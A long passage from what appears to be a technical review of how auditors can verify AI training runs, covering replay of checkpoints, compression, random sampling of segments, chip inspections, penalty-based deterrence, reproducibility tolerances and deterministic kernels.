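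In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) designed a training run to be replayed. They released a model with 1.6 billion weights, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that replays any step on a single ordinary machine. Their data order depends only on the seed and the list of source files, so one machine reads the same batches in the same order as the whole cluster did. They compute each random number directly from the seed and its position, because ordinary generators give different results when the work is split differently. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, though they used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both demonstrations are far smaller than pre-training a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

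Incomplete records can make exact replay impossible even for small models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat training runs released by the research institute Ai2. The researchers had the exact initial weights and data order, but the checkpoints didn't include the training settings, so they had to recover those from Ai2's scripts. Their rerun ended with different weights from Ai2's, and two of their own runs differed from each other by a similar amount.

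The developer also has to plan for replay from the start. Training software often has a deterministic mode that makes a run repeatable but slows it down. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found in its experiments that training in this mode diverged from training with the default settings from the first steps, so turning it on only for the audit would not reproduce a run that was originally done without it.

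Even with complete records, hardware faults can prevent an exact replay. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a replay won't repeat the fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of this size. If they were spread at random over about 1,150 segments of 1,000 steps, they would hit between a twelfth and more than half of the segments. A segment of 10,000 steps would contain between one and nine on average. Some faults will leave the weights unchanged, so fewer segments would actually fail. When a fault does change the weights, the replay can't match the original run from that point until the next saved checkpoint, which is a strong reason to keep checkpoints close together.

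### Compression

Lossless compression returns exactly the original bits, so the hashes still match. Because neighboring checkpoints are similar, the usual method is to store the first in full and then only the changes from each checkpoint to the next. In *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, Waddington and Constantinescu (2025) tested this on public checkpoints and reduced them to about 60% of their original size. Their program compressed 2.78 GiB per second on 16 processor cores. At that speed, compressing a 5.7 TB state would take about 32 minutes, much less than the hour and a half between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

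*ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) reports better ratios for the 16-bit weights of BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model. Near the end of training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart shrank to 33% of their original size. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart shrank to 67% early in the run and 46% late in it. Keeping a tenth as many checkpoints late in training would therefore cut storage by a factor of about seven rather than ten. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports a similar 38% for late checkpoints of another model, Amber.

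A full state compresses much less well, because most of it consists of 32-bit numbers whose last digits are close to random. Srinivasan Ashok's method only reduced a small model with 32-bit weights to 79% of its original size, and the paper did not test optimizer states. If the master copy shrank to 79% and the averages did not shrink, a state without the redundant 16-bit copy would take about 11 bytes per weight instead of 12, and the 1,000-step record would still need about 4.5 PB.

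Storing differences also makes each checkpoint depend on earlier ones. To restore the hundredth in a chain, the developer has to decode all those before it. This would take about 39 hours for full states of the 405B model on one 16-core machine, at the decompression speed that Waddington and Constantinescu measured. One damaged file would also make all the later ones unreadable. Storing every tenth checkpoint in full limits both problems but loses some of the space savings.

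Lossy compression saves more. *BitSnap* (2025) reports a 16-fold reduction for weights and a twofold reduction for optimizer states, which it achieves by replacing each value with one of a small set of representative values. But a developer who committed to a hash of the original state and kept only the compressed version can't open the commitment, because changing even one bit of a file changes its hash.

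The developer could commit to the compressed version instead. The auditor's rerun would then start from averages that the real run never used and end at slightly different weights, so the auditor would have to allow small differences, which a forger could exploit. For an exact match, the developer would have to continue the original run from the compressed state after every save, which could affect the model's quality.

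## Checking a random sample instead of the whole run

An auditor can learn a lot about a training run by rerunning a small random sample of it. The sample size needed depends on what fraction of the record is false and how certain the auditor wants to be of noticing, and hardly at all on the length of the run.

### How many segments to rerun

Call a segment false if its recorded data and settings don't really lead from its first checkpoint to its last. Suppose a fraction f of a developer's segments is false. An auditor who reruns one segment at random has a probability of 1 − f of picking a true one and noticing nothing. With q independent picks, the probability of noticing nothing falls to (1 − f)^q, so the auditor finds at least one false segment with probability

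p = 1 − (1 − f)^q

Solving for the number of segments gives

q = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of the segments are false and the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, q = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the auditor has to rerun 59 segments. If only 1% are false, the auditor has to rerun 299. When the false fraction f is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/f segments, so halving f roughly doubles the number to rerun.

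This formula lets the auditor pick the same segment twice, which nobody would do in practice. When the auditor picks q different segments out of n, of which m are false, the probability of missing every false one is

C(n − m, q) / C(n, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items out of n. For a record of 1,000 segments and a 95% chance of detection, the two methods compare as follows:

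| False segments out of 1,000 | Picks needed if repeats can occur | Picks needed without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 29 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 |
| 10 | 299 | 258 |
| 2 | 1,497 | 777 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 950 |

Never checking the same segment twice makes a large difference when few segments are false, but almost none when many are. With a single false segment, the chance of finding it is q/n, the share of the run that the auditor reruns. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor must rerun 95% of the training, because the segments that pass don't reveal which of the remaining ones is false.

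In the 405B run, one segment in 1,000 would hold about 16 billion tokens of text, which is plenty of room for a forbidden dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, expect any check that costs much less than the original run to miss a record that is wrong about only a few data points, so they concentrate on falsifications that affect a substantial share of the data.

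If 5% or more of the record were false, all 59 sampled segments would pass less than one time in twenty. An auditor who finds that they all pass can report this, but can't conclude that the record is true.

A budget of 1% of the training compute is enough to check ten segments out of 1,000. If 5% of the segments are false, checking ten at random finds at least one about 40% of the time. If 1% are false, the chance is just under 10%. The chance reaches 95% only if the developer has falsified about a quarter of the run.

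All these figures hold only if a false segment always fails when the auditor reruns it. The auditor has to tolerate small differences caused by hardware noise, so a minor falsification could pass. If a rerun exposes a false segment with probability κ, then κf replaces f in the formula. With κ = 1/2 and 5% of segments false, the auditor needs to rerun 119 segments instead of 59.

### Trading storage against retraining

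The auditor can make each rerun cheaper by having the developer save checkpoints more often. Suppose a run has N steps, segments of k steps and checkpoints of S bytes. The developer stores N/k checkpoints, and the auditor reruns qk of the N steps:

storage = (N/k) × S

retrained share = qk/N

Storage multiplied by the fraction of training rerun equals qS, whatever the segment length, so cutting the retraining to a tenth takes ten times the storage. For the 405B model with q = 59, the product is about 335 TB. If the developer stores 5.7 PB, the auditor reruns 5.9% of the training. Storing 57 PB reduces that to 0.59%.

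The product stays the same, but the total bill does not. At the prices assumed earlier ($240 per terabyte per year, and $100 million for the run), it looks like this:

| Steps per segment | Storage | Retrained share | One year's storage | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 PB | 0.59% | $13.6 million | $0.6 million | $14.2 million |
| 480 | 11.8 PB | 2.8% | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $5.7 million |
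| 1,000 | 5.7 PB | 5.9% | $1.4 million | $5.9 million | $7.3 million |

The total cost is lowest when storage and retraining cost the same, which here happens with about 480 steps between checkpoints. Even then, the audit adds nearly 6% to the cost of the run. Finishing the inspection sooner reduces the total more than choosing a better interval does. If the auditor finishes within a month of the files' creation, the best interval drops to about 140 steps and the total to about $1.6 million.

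If the developer would have kept a checkpoint every 100 steps anyway, the main extra cost is rerunning 59 short segments. That costs about $600,000, which fits within a 1% budget.

The files for 59 segments of the 405B run total about 380 TB regardless of segment length, and transferring them over a 10-gigabit link would take about three and a half days.

The trade-off assumes that f stays the same when the segments get shorter. This is roughly true if the developer falsified one long stretch of training, but not if the false steps are scattered. Suppose one step in every 1,000 is false, evenly spaced through the run. With 1,000-step segments, every segment contains a false step, so the auditor needs to rerun only one. With 100-step segments, only a tenth contain a false step, so the auditor needs to rerun 29, or 2,900 steps in all. Longer segments therefore let the auditor find scattered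 changes by rerunning fewer steps, provided that a single false step still makes a visible difference a thousand steps later.

### Choosing segments by suspicion

Random sampling spends most of the auditor's effort on honest segments. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple rule for looking for the false ones directly. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between each pair of adjacent checkpoints, ranks these changes within every epoch, and reruns the Q segments with the largest changes.

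They give two reasons for expecting false segments to be near the top of the list. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps to avoid overshooting, while a forger who wants to use less computation than the real run has to cover the same distance in larger ones. A forger's errors should also be easier to see in a large change than in a small one.

The rule has the same trade-off between storage and retraining, with q equal to Q times the number of epochs. Jia and colleagues tested their scheme on image classifiers trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Developers of such models commonly save one checkpoint per epoch. Each epoch is then a single segment, so rerunning the largest segment in every epoch repeats the entire run. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, rerunning one segment per epoch repeats a tenth of the training.

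Even that sample would expose nearly all of the training data to the auditor. Each epoch uses every example once, so an example has a one-in-ten chance per epoch of falling into the rerun segment. Over 200 epochs, the chance of never being included is 0.9^200, which is practically zero. An audit exposes much less of the data when a language model reads most of its text only once. If the auditor reruns 5.9% of the segments, the developer has to supply only about 5.9% of the text.

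To rank the changes, the auditor has to read the weights from every checkpoint. For 1,000 checkpoints of the 405B model, that is 810 TB, which takes about a week to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. If the auditor picks segments at random instead, they need only the files for those segments.

Later work found that forgers could evade the largest-change rule. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) see this as a general weakness of fixed rules for choosing which segments to check, because a forger who knows the rule can design the record around it. A uniform random draw removes this advantage because every segment is equally likely to be checked, so the probability of detection depends on how many segments are false, not on which ones.

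The auditor has to draw the sample after the developer has committed to the record, as in the protocols described earlier. Otherwise the developer could train only the selected segments honestly and make up the rest. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the developer publishes a hash for every stage (their term for a segment) before the auditor draws the sample with secret random numbers.

A developer might worry that the auditor's sample isn't truly random. In a version of the protocol with several auditors, each contributes a random number, and the combined numbers determine the sample. A developer and an auditor could use the same method. Both would have to publish a hash of their number before either revealed it, because otherwise whoever revealed last could choose a number to influence the sample.

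Auditors can still use suspicion to supplement random sampling. An auditor able to check 59 segments could draw 49 at random and choose the other ten because they look odd. The random sample alone would still have about a 92% chance of catching a record that is 5% false, so a developer who evaded every test for oddness would gain little.

Choi and colleagues show what such a supplement can add. They trained a language model with 124 million weights, saved 18 segments, and secretly added data to one of them. In one version they added 50% more text from the same source, and in another 5% more from a collection of computer code. In both cases the affected segment stood out in a plot of weight changes, and rerunning it confirmed the discrepancy. A single random pick would have found it one time in 18. They concede that a modest addition to only a few segments would escape both the plot and the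 random sample. (Their tests of what each checkpoint has memorized can flag further segments for rerunning.)

### Sampling chips

Shavit's chip inspections, which can also reveal runs that the developer never declared, rely on nearly the same mathematics.

Shavit asks how many chips an auditor must inspect to find at least one that logged a piece of a forbidden run. Let H be the compute threshold in FLOP, a the FLOP that one chip can do per day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the developer owns. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The chip must also have logged a snapshot. If each chip logs r snapshots per day on average, at random times, it logs at least one during a monitoring period of T_m days with probability 1 − e^(−r·T_m). The product of these two probabilities takes the place of f, and the number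 of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−r·T_m)))] × T_m/T

The last factor accounts for a long run passing through several rounds of inspection.

A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run, where H is the threshold, doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP, whose second half produces snapshots that do prove one. Shavit considers this tolerable because a model's performance improves only slowly with compute, and an auditor who disagrees can halve H.

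One row of his table is for a threshold of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a projection for a model with 280 billion weights. It assumes H100 chips, one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end:

| Chips the developer owns | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to inspect per year | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

In each case the auditor inspects less than 1% of the developer's chips per year. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. This happens at the data center or at a neutral site that the developer ships the chip to.

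Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of this size. He assumes there are ten million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. The auditor would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

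His formula becomes simpler when the run uses only a small part of the stock. With the same settings, the number of chips to inspect each month is about 2.4 times the compute the entire stock could supply in that month, divided by the threshold H. The number of inspections therefore doubles if the world's computing capacity doubles, and halves if the threshold doubles.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so catching a run of that size means setting H to half of that. With Shavit's assumed stock, equal to 30 million H100s, the auditor would need 121 inspectors to carry out about 121,000 inspections a year. With a stock equal to 100 million H100s, it would need about 400 inspectors. Catching every run above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires an H of 5 × 10^24. Even with the smaller stock, that would take about 460 inspectors, twice Shavit's figure.

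In one respect, these estimates overstate the number of inspections an auditor would need, because the formula assumes that every chip runs at its full theoretical speed. At Meta's reported speed, the 405B run would take 67 days on 16,384 chips, about two and a half times the chip-days the formula gives. A real run would therefore leave snapshots on more chips, making one easier to find.

A developer gains little by spreading a run over more time. Using fewer chips makes each inspection less likely to find one that was used in the run, but the auditor makes more inspections before the run ends. Shavit calculates that spreading the run out raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Pooling chips is more worrying, because if several companies each lend a small part of their stock to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders, an audit of any one of them will probably find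 nothing. Shavit proposes sampling from all developers as if they were one, which is the case the worldwide estimates above cover.

If the developer responds to the discovery of a snapshot with a false transcript, the auditor must also expose the transcript by rerunning segments. If the auditor has a 90% chance of finding a snapshot and then a 95% chance of exposing the transcript, the chance of doing both is about 86%.

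### How penalties reduce the sample

An auditor who only needs to deter cheating can often manage with a much smaller sample. As explained earlier, a developer who gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if the auditor finds it has reason to comply once the probability of detection is above G/(G + L). Putting this probability into the formula for q gives

q = ln(1 + G/L) / (−ln(1 − f))

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of detection needed | Segments if 5% are false | Segments if 1% are false |
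|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times the gain | 77% | 29 | 146 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 14 | 69 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 3 | 11 |

The top row shows the earlier example of a 3% fine for a violation worth 10% of turnover. With a penalty of nine times the gain, checking 11 segments is enough to deter a developer from falsifying 1% of the record, whereas a 95% chance of finding the falsification requires checking 299. Rerunning 11 segments of 1,000 steps takes just over 1% of the run's compute.

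Zhao and colleagues call a protocol incentive-secure if honest training pays better than any form of cheating. The setting they study is a market in which a customer or a blockchain pays someone to train a model, and the trainer may be tempted to skip part of the work. Suppose that the payment is R, that honest training costs M, and that the trainer does only a fraction ρ of the stages honestly. If the auditor checks α stages and pays nothing after a failure, the trainer's expected profit is about

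ρ^α × R − ρM

Suppose training costs M, the payment is 2M, and the auditor checks ten stages. A trainer who does 90% of the work passes with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. That trainer spends 0.9M and expects to receive 0.7M, an average loss of 0.2M, while an honest trainer earns a profit of M. In this example, losing the payment is enough to punish cheating, even without a fine.

Their theorems give a number of checks that guarantees this result. Let T now be the number of stages, β the ratio M/R, and κ, as before, the probability that a check exposes a false stage. If trainers don't have to race each other for the payment, these numbers are enough:

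without a fine: α ≥ 2 ln(T/β) / κ

with a fine of γ times the payment: α > β / (γκ)

With 1,000 stages, a payment of twice the cost and a check that never fails, the first condition requires checking 16 stages. A fine equal to the payment reduces that to one. The second formula doesn't contain T, so a longer run needs no more checks. Both formulas give safe upper limits. In the paper's simulations, a single check without a fine was enough to make honesty the most profitable choice when there was no race. A race to finish first makes skipping work more attractive and can raise the number of checks required.

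The measurements of the auditor's workload used a larger sample of 50 stages out of 1,000 and no fine. Checking an honest run took each auditor 6.1% of the training time. The auditor also had to receive data equal to 14.0% of everything the training generated for one model and 18.3% for the other. Both were small image classifiers that trained on a single gaming GPU in less than an hour. For the 405B run, the files for 50 segments would come to about 6% of the full record, so the data percentages don't apply to large models. The time percentage should apply better, since it comes mostly from rerunning 5% of the stages.

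The remaining 1.1% comes from a measure to make sure the auditors do their checks. If an audit deters all cheating, auditors whose pay depends on finding cheats have none to find, and do best by approving everything without looking. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the trainer plant harmless irregularities by training a fifth of the stages with one of two alternative random seeds. Auditors earn a reward for each planted stage they identify correctly and pay a penalty for a wrong report, so they have to do the reruns. Five auditors check the same stages to settle disagreements. Together they use about 30% of the original training time, far above the 1% that Shavit thinks developers would easily accept. A government that trusts its own inspectors could use one team and leave out the planted stages.

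The incentive argument is weaker for enforcing rules on AI training than for paying contractors. A contractor's savings are proportional to the work skipped, and skipping more work raises the chance of detection. A developer who hides forbidden data usually wants its effect on the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may profit from producing an incorrect model, and suggest adding tests for anomalies in that case. If all the forbidden data fits into one of 1,000 segments, a random sample of ten segments has a 1% chance of including it, so the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the gain to deter the developer.

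## Reproducing a training segment closely enough to judge it

After rerunning a segment, the auditor has to decide whether the resulting weights match the recorded ones. They can differ slightly even if the developer's record is honest, and they may not differ much more if the developer cleverly falsified the segment. Either the auditor sets a limit on how much the weights may differ, or the developer trains in a way that lets an honest segment be reproduced exactly.

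### Why two honest runs differ

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, using the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144. Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125, a difference of about two millionths. Rounded to 16 bits, the sums become 23.390625 and 23.375, and the gap between them is 8,192 times as wide. This happens because the smaller sum lies exactly halfway between those two values and rounds down, while the larger lies just above halfway and rounds up.

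Many numbers inside the 405B model are sums of 16,384 products. A GPU divides such sums among threads that run in parallel, and GPUs with different numbers of compute units divide them differently. Even on a single GPU, threads can finish in a different order between runs, because the time they wait for memory varies.

Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but the weights from different types drifted steadily apart, and final accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

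### Allowing for small differences

Choi and colleagues measure a mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

e_i = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)]

Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ_i is the auditor's result from rerunning it. The segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if e_i stays below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, given the hardware's random noise.

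If the recorded weights and the auditor's weights each moved a distance of 10 and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. Dividing by the movement matters because weights move further in some segments than in others, so a fixed distance limit would be too strict for some segments and too loose for others. A forger who skips a segment and records the same checkpoint at both ends gets an error of 200%, because the recorded weights didn't move and the average movement is therefore half the distance between the two results.

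With a higher ε, the auditor rejects fewer honest segments but accepts more false ones. Even if each honest segment has only a 1% chance of failing, an audit of 59 honest segments has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 5%, the auditor has to choose an ε at which fewer than one honest segment in a thousand fails. But a higher ε makes each rerun less likely to expose a false segment, so the auditor has to rerun more segments.

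A forger can also exploit the tolerance by shifting the recorded weights slightly at the end of every segment. Each rerun starts from the recorded checkpoint, so no single rerun shows the accumulated shift. With an ε of 1% and 1,000 segments, shifts in the same direction could add up to about ten segments' worth of movement. According to Srivastava and colleagues, earlier research had shown that forgers can use hardware noise to get past tests that compare weights.

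### Measuring the tolerance

Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck, a framework for scientific training runs, bases the tolerance on measured error. A scientist first experiments freely, then posts a full specification of one training run to a shared ledger. The scientist and a verifier each train a model to that specification. The verifier reruns segments of its own run, finds the largest error, and sets the tolerance at ten times that value (with a minimum of 0.0001). It then reruns ten 50-step segments of the scientist's run and rejects the run if the error in any segment exceeds the tolerance.

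SciCheck also has a statistical judge, which compares 15 or 16 summary numbers per training step with those from the verifier's run. One measures how much the gradient's entries agree in sign and size. If a cheater flips the sign of a fraction s of the entries, this measure falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, so flipping 10% leaves 64% and flipping 30% leaves 16%. With the paper's settings, this check catches cheaters who flip more than about 14% to 18% of the entries.

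The tests used three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. SciCheck rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted training data. It accepted all honest runs of two of the networks but rejected 4.4% of those of the third, an image classifier. Invented training was harder to catch:

| Share of the run invented | Invented runs accepted | Most that should pass if every false segment fails |
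|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

Almost all of this accuracy came from the reruns. The forger filled the invented part of the record with slightly altered statistics from real training, and none of the statistical detectors in the paper could tell these runs from honest ones. The paper does not test a forger who builds false checkpoints specifically to pass a rerun.

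Calibration worked poorly for the image classifier, because some of its GPU operations don't give exactly the same result each time. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier's own run, so the verdict depended partly on chance. With a tolerance of 0.84, a result passes even if it is off by 84% of the segment's whole movement. In one case, the scientist had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. In the tests with 300,000 weights, the reruns wrongly rejected three honest runs, but they rejected none when a new verifier run set the tolerance.

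SciCheck saves storage by committing one epoch at a time and then deleting every segment the verifier hasn't drawn. For the network with the largest checkpoints, which had 300,000 weights, this reduced peak storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. However, the scientist learns after each epoch which segments were drawn, and once all ten draws have been made, they can invent the rest of the run without risk of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, so that the scientist can't use past draws to predict later ones.

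At 300,000 weights, verification took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once. The ten reruns took less than a second, compared with 6 to 25 seconds for retraining. Most of the time went into the verifier's own full training run, which nobody could afford for a frontier model. An auditor could instead calibrate the tolerance by running a few segments twice from the same checkpoint. This would measure the noise of the auditor's hardware but miss any systematic difference from the developer's.

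### Copying the developer's rounding

If a rerun matches the record bit for bit, the auditor can simply compare two 32-byte hashes, without setting a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across different GPU types in 2024. Their trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds it to 32 bits before starting the next layer. Differences in the order of addition affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, and rounding usually removes them.

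Rounding to 32 bits can fail to make two GPUs agree when a result lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit values, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and an auditor whose GPU rounded the other way copies the trainer's choice. But if a result lies very close to a 32-bit value, the two GPUs' results can fall on either side of it and both round to it correctly, one by rounding down and the other by rounding up. Copying the trainer's direction would then give the auditor the wrong number, so the trainer marks such entries "ignore".

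Tests of the method used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor produced identical weights with every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

After compression, each training step added 91 to 96 MB to the log for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2. For its most exact comparison, the original proof-of-learning scheme would need a checkpoint at every step. Each GPT-2 checkpoint takes 2.78 GB, about 140 times as much as one step of the log. Nearly all of the log was unnecessary, since GPT-2's had about 92 million entries per step and the auditor needed to correct its rounding about 21 times.

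A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU type could try different roundings in these few cases and keep the model they like best. Every model they can choose from still comes from the declared data and settings, so they can't plant a backdoor of their choice this way.

The method does not scale well to today's largest runs, because the log grows with the amount of text. With GPT-2, which trained on 512 tokens per step, the log took about 35 KB per token. At that rate, a 16-million-token step of the 405B run would add more than 500 GB. The 405B model is also about 20 times as wide and ten times as deep as GPT-2, so the log for a single step could far exceed the 5.7 TB of a full checkpoint. Large runs use 16-bit arithmetic for speed and would lose much of it in higher precision. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many machines to future work.

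### What deterministic training costs now

An auditor with the same type of GPU as the developer doesn't need a rounding log if the developer uses kernels that always add in the same order. Fixing the random seeds is not enough. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, treats seeded runs and bitwise determinism as separate goals, and describes only seeded runs as having low overhead.

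Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using eight H100 GPUs:

| Tokens per sequence | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in its sequence. By itself, this pass takes 23% to 82% longer in deterministic mode, with larger slowdowns for longer sequences. Deterministic matrix multiplication adds only about 0.8% to the time of a training step. *DASH* (2026) schedules the attention work more efficiently, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. If the full speedup applied to the 82% case, the slowdown would fall to about 42%.

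The 7B test left out tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs that must then add up their partial results at every layer. Within one machine, the fastest way to add these results isn't deterministic for messages above 128 MB, and the deterministic alternatives lose 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say even the faster alternative could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, but elsewhere in the same paper they expect the effect to be small because GPUs can exchange data while they compute. They haven't measured it in a complete run. A purpose-built program for adding the partial results might avoid most of the loss.

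If determinism slows a $100 million run by 1.6% to 8.2%, it adds $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost. The developer has to run every step deterministically because it can't know which segments the auditor will draw. Determinism can therefore cost more than the reruns, which come to about $600,000 for 59 segments of 100 steps. Even the low end exceeds an audit budget of 1% of the run's cost, or $1 million.

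Some developers already train this way for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for both training and inference (running a finished model), with "minimal performance overhead". The kernels help the company reproduce its training and get the same bits in training and inference. The report says that avoiding one common method of splitting long sums may slow work on very small batches. Because DeepSeek is describing its own software, this is weaker evidence than the step times above.

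Overheads measured in inference are much higher. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of a model with 8 billion weights, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. The kernels added about 61.5% to the running time. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported reducing the overhead to 34.35% with the same kernels.

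These kernels meet a stricter requirement called batch invariance, which means they give the same answer to a request whatever else is in the batch. This matters for a server because its batch size changes with the requests that arrive together, and GPUs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A pre-training segment doesn't need this, because the transcript fixes every batch. That accounts for much of the gap between a slowdown of a few percent and one of 34% to 62%. The software is also still improving. *Detent* (2026), which makes the choice of kernel independent of the batch, claims "near-stock speed" for batch-invariant inference.

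Batch invariance becomes useful to an auditor in reinforcement learning, where confirming that the recorded answers came from the declared model requires generating them again, probably in different batches. It would also help if the auditor has fewer GPUs than the developer and may have to give each one a different share of the work. *Detent* describes an existing method, TBIK, whose output stays the same however many GPUs share each layer.

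### When chips make mistakes

Deterministic software can't prevent silent data corruption, the unreported hardware faults that make some exact replays fail. For the estimate of 100 to 1,000 such events mentioned earlier, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumed the 405B run took 10 million GPU-hours and applied published rates for large data centers of one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

That assumption looks low. At Meta's reported speed, 16,384 GPUs would need 67 days, or about 26 million GPU-hours, which raises the estimate to between 260 and 2,600 events. If these events occurred at random times, between about 20% and 90% of the 1,000-step segments would contain at least one. For 100-step segments, the range falls to between 2% and 20%. Even if only some of these segments fail an exact comparison, an auditor who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse honest developers.

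The auditor's own GPUs also produce errors. Rerunning a 1,000-step segment takes about 23,000 GPU-hours, in which 0.2 to 2.3 errors are expected. The auditor should therefore repeat any rerun that doesn't match the developer's record. If the second rerun matches the record, the error was in the auditor's first rerun. If the two reruns match each other but not the record, the developer's run contained either an error or a falsification.

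If the developer published a hash for every step, the auditor can find the first step where the two runs differ. The hashes won't match for the rest of the segment either, so the auditor then has to go back to checking whether the distance between the runs is within a tolerance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults. Real faults should occur at random and be more common on chips with known problems, such as overheating or bad memory. They list a statistical test for distinguishing real faults from deliberate changes as an open problem, and think it requires better data on how current chips fail. Until such a test exists, a developer could exploit any allowance for faults. If the auditor excuses mismatches in up to 10% of segments, a developer could falsify several percent of the run and attribute the mismatches to hardware.

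### Who reruns the segment

To reproduce a training segment exactly, the auditor needs the same type of chip as the developer. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3 differ in the order in which they add products, how they round, and how they treat extremely small numbers. The auditor also needs the same kernels, and has to keep the hardware and software working for as long as old records remain open to audit. If the audit allows a tolerance, the auditor can use other chips but has to accept larger differences from the original results.

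The auditor's cluster can be smaller than the developer's if the audit can take longer. At Meta's reported speed, 1,000 late steps of the 405B run take 16,384 GPUs about 100 minutes. A cluster of 1,024 equally efficient GPUs would take about 27 hours, so auditing 59 such segments would take more than two months. If each segment were 100 steps, all 59 would take about a week.

Whoever runs the cluster gains access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the auditor may see the data and weights and will keep them confidential. Srivastava and colleagues note that only auditors whom the developer trusts with the weights can use their method on a secret model. A commercial developer may accept an audit by a hired firm on those terms, but a state is unlikely to show its training data to a rival.

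Shavit's neutral cluster is meant for such cases. It only needs to send out a verdict, so a very slow outgoing link would be enough. At 1,000 bits per second, secretly copying out the 810 GB of weights would take about 205 years, but a two-page description of a new training technique, perhaps 40,000 bits, would take 40 seconds. A slow link therefore protects the weights far better than it protects ideas, so someone still has to check each outgoing message.

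A shared cluster also costs money while its chips sit idle between audits, and it needs suitable chips for every developer it covers. Both sides have to inspect the hardware, because the developer fears leaks and the auditor fears a machine rigged to report a match even when the results differ. The risk of rigging is greatest if the developer designs its own chips, since an exact rerun would then depend on the developer's own hardware.

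## Checking checkpoints without retraining

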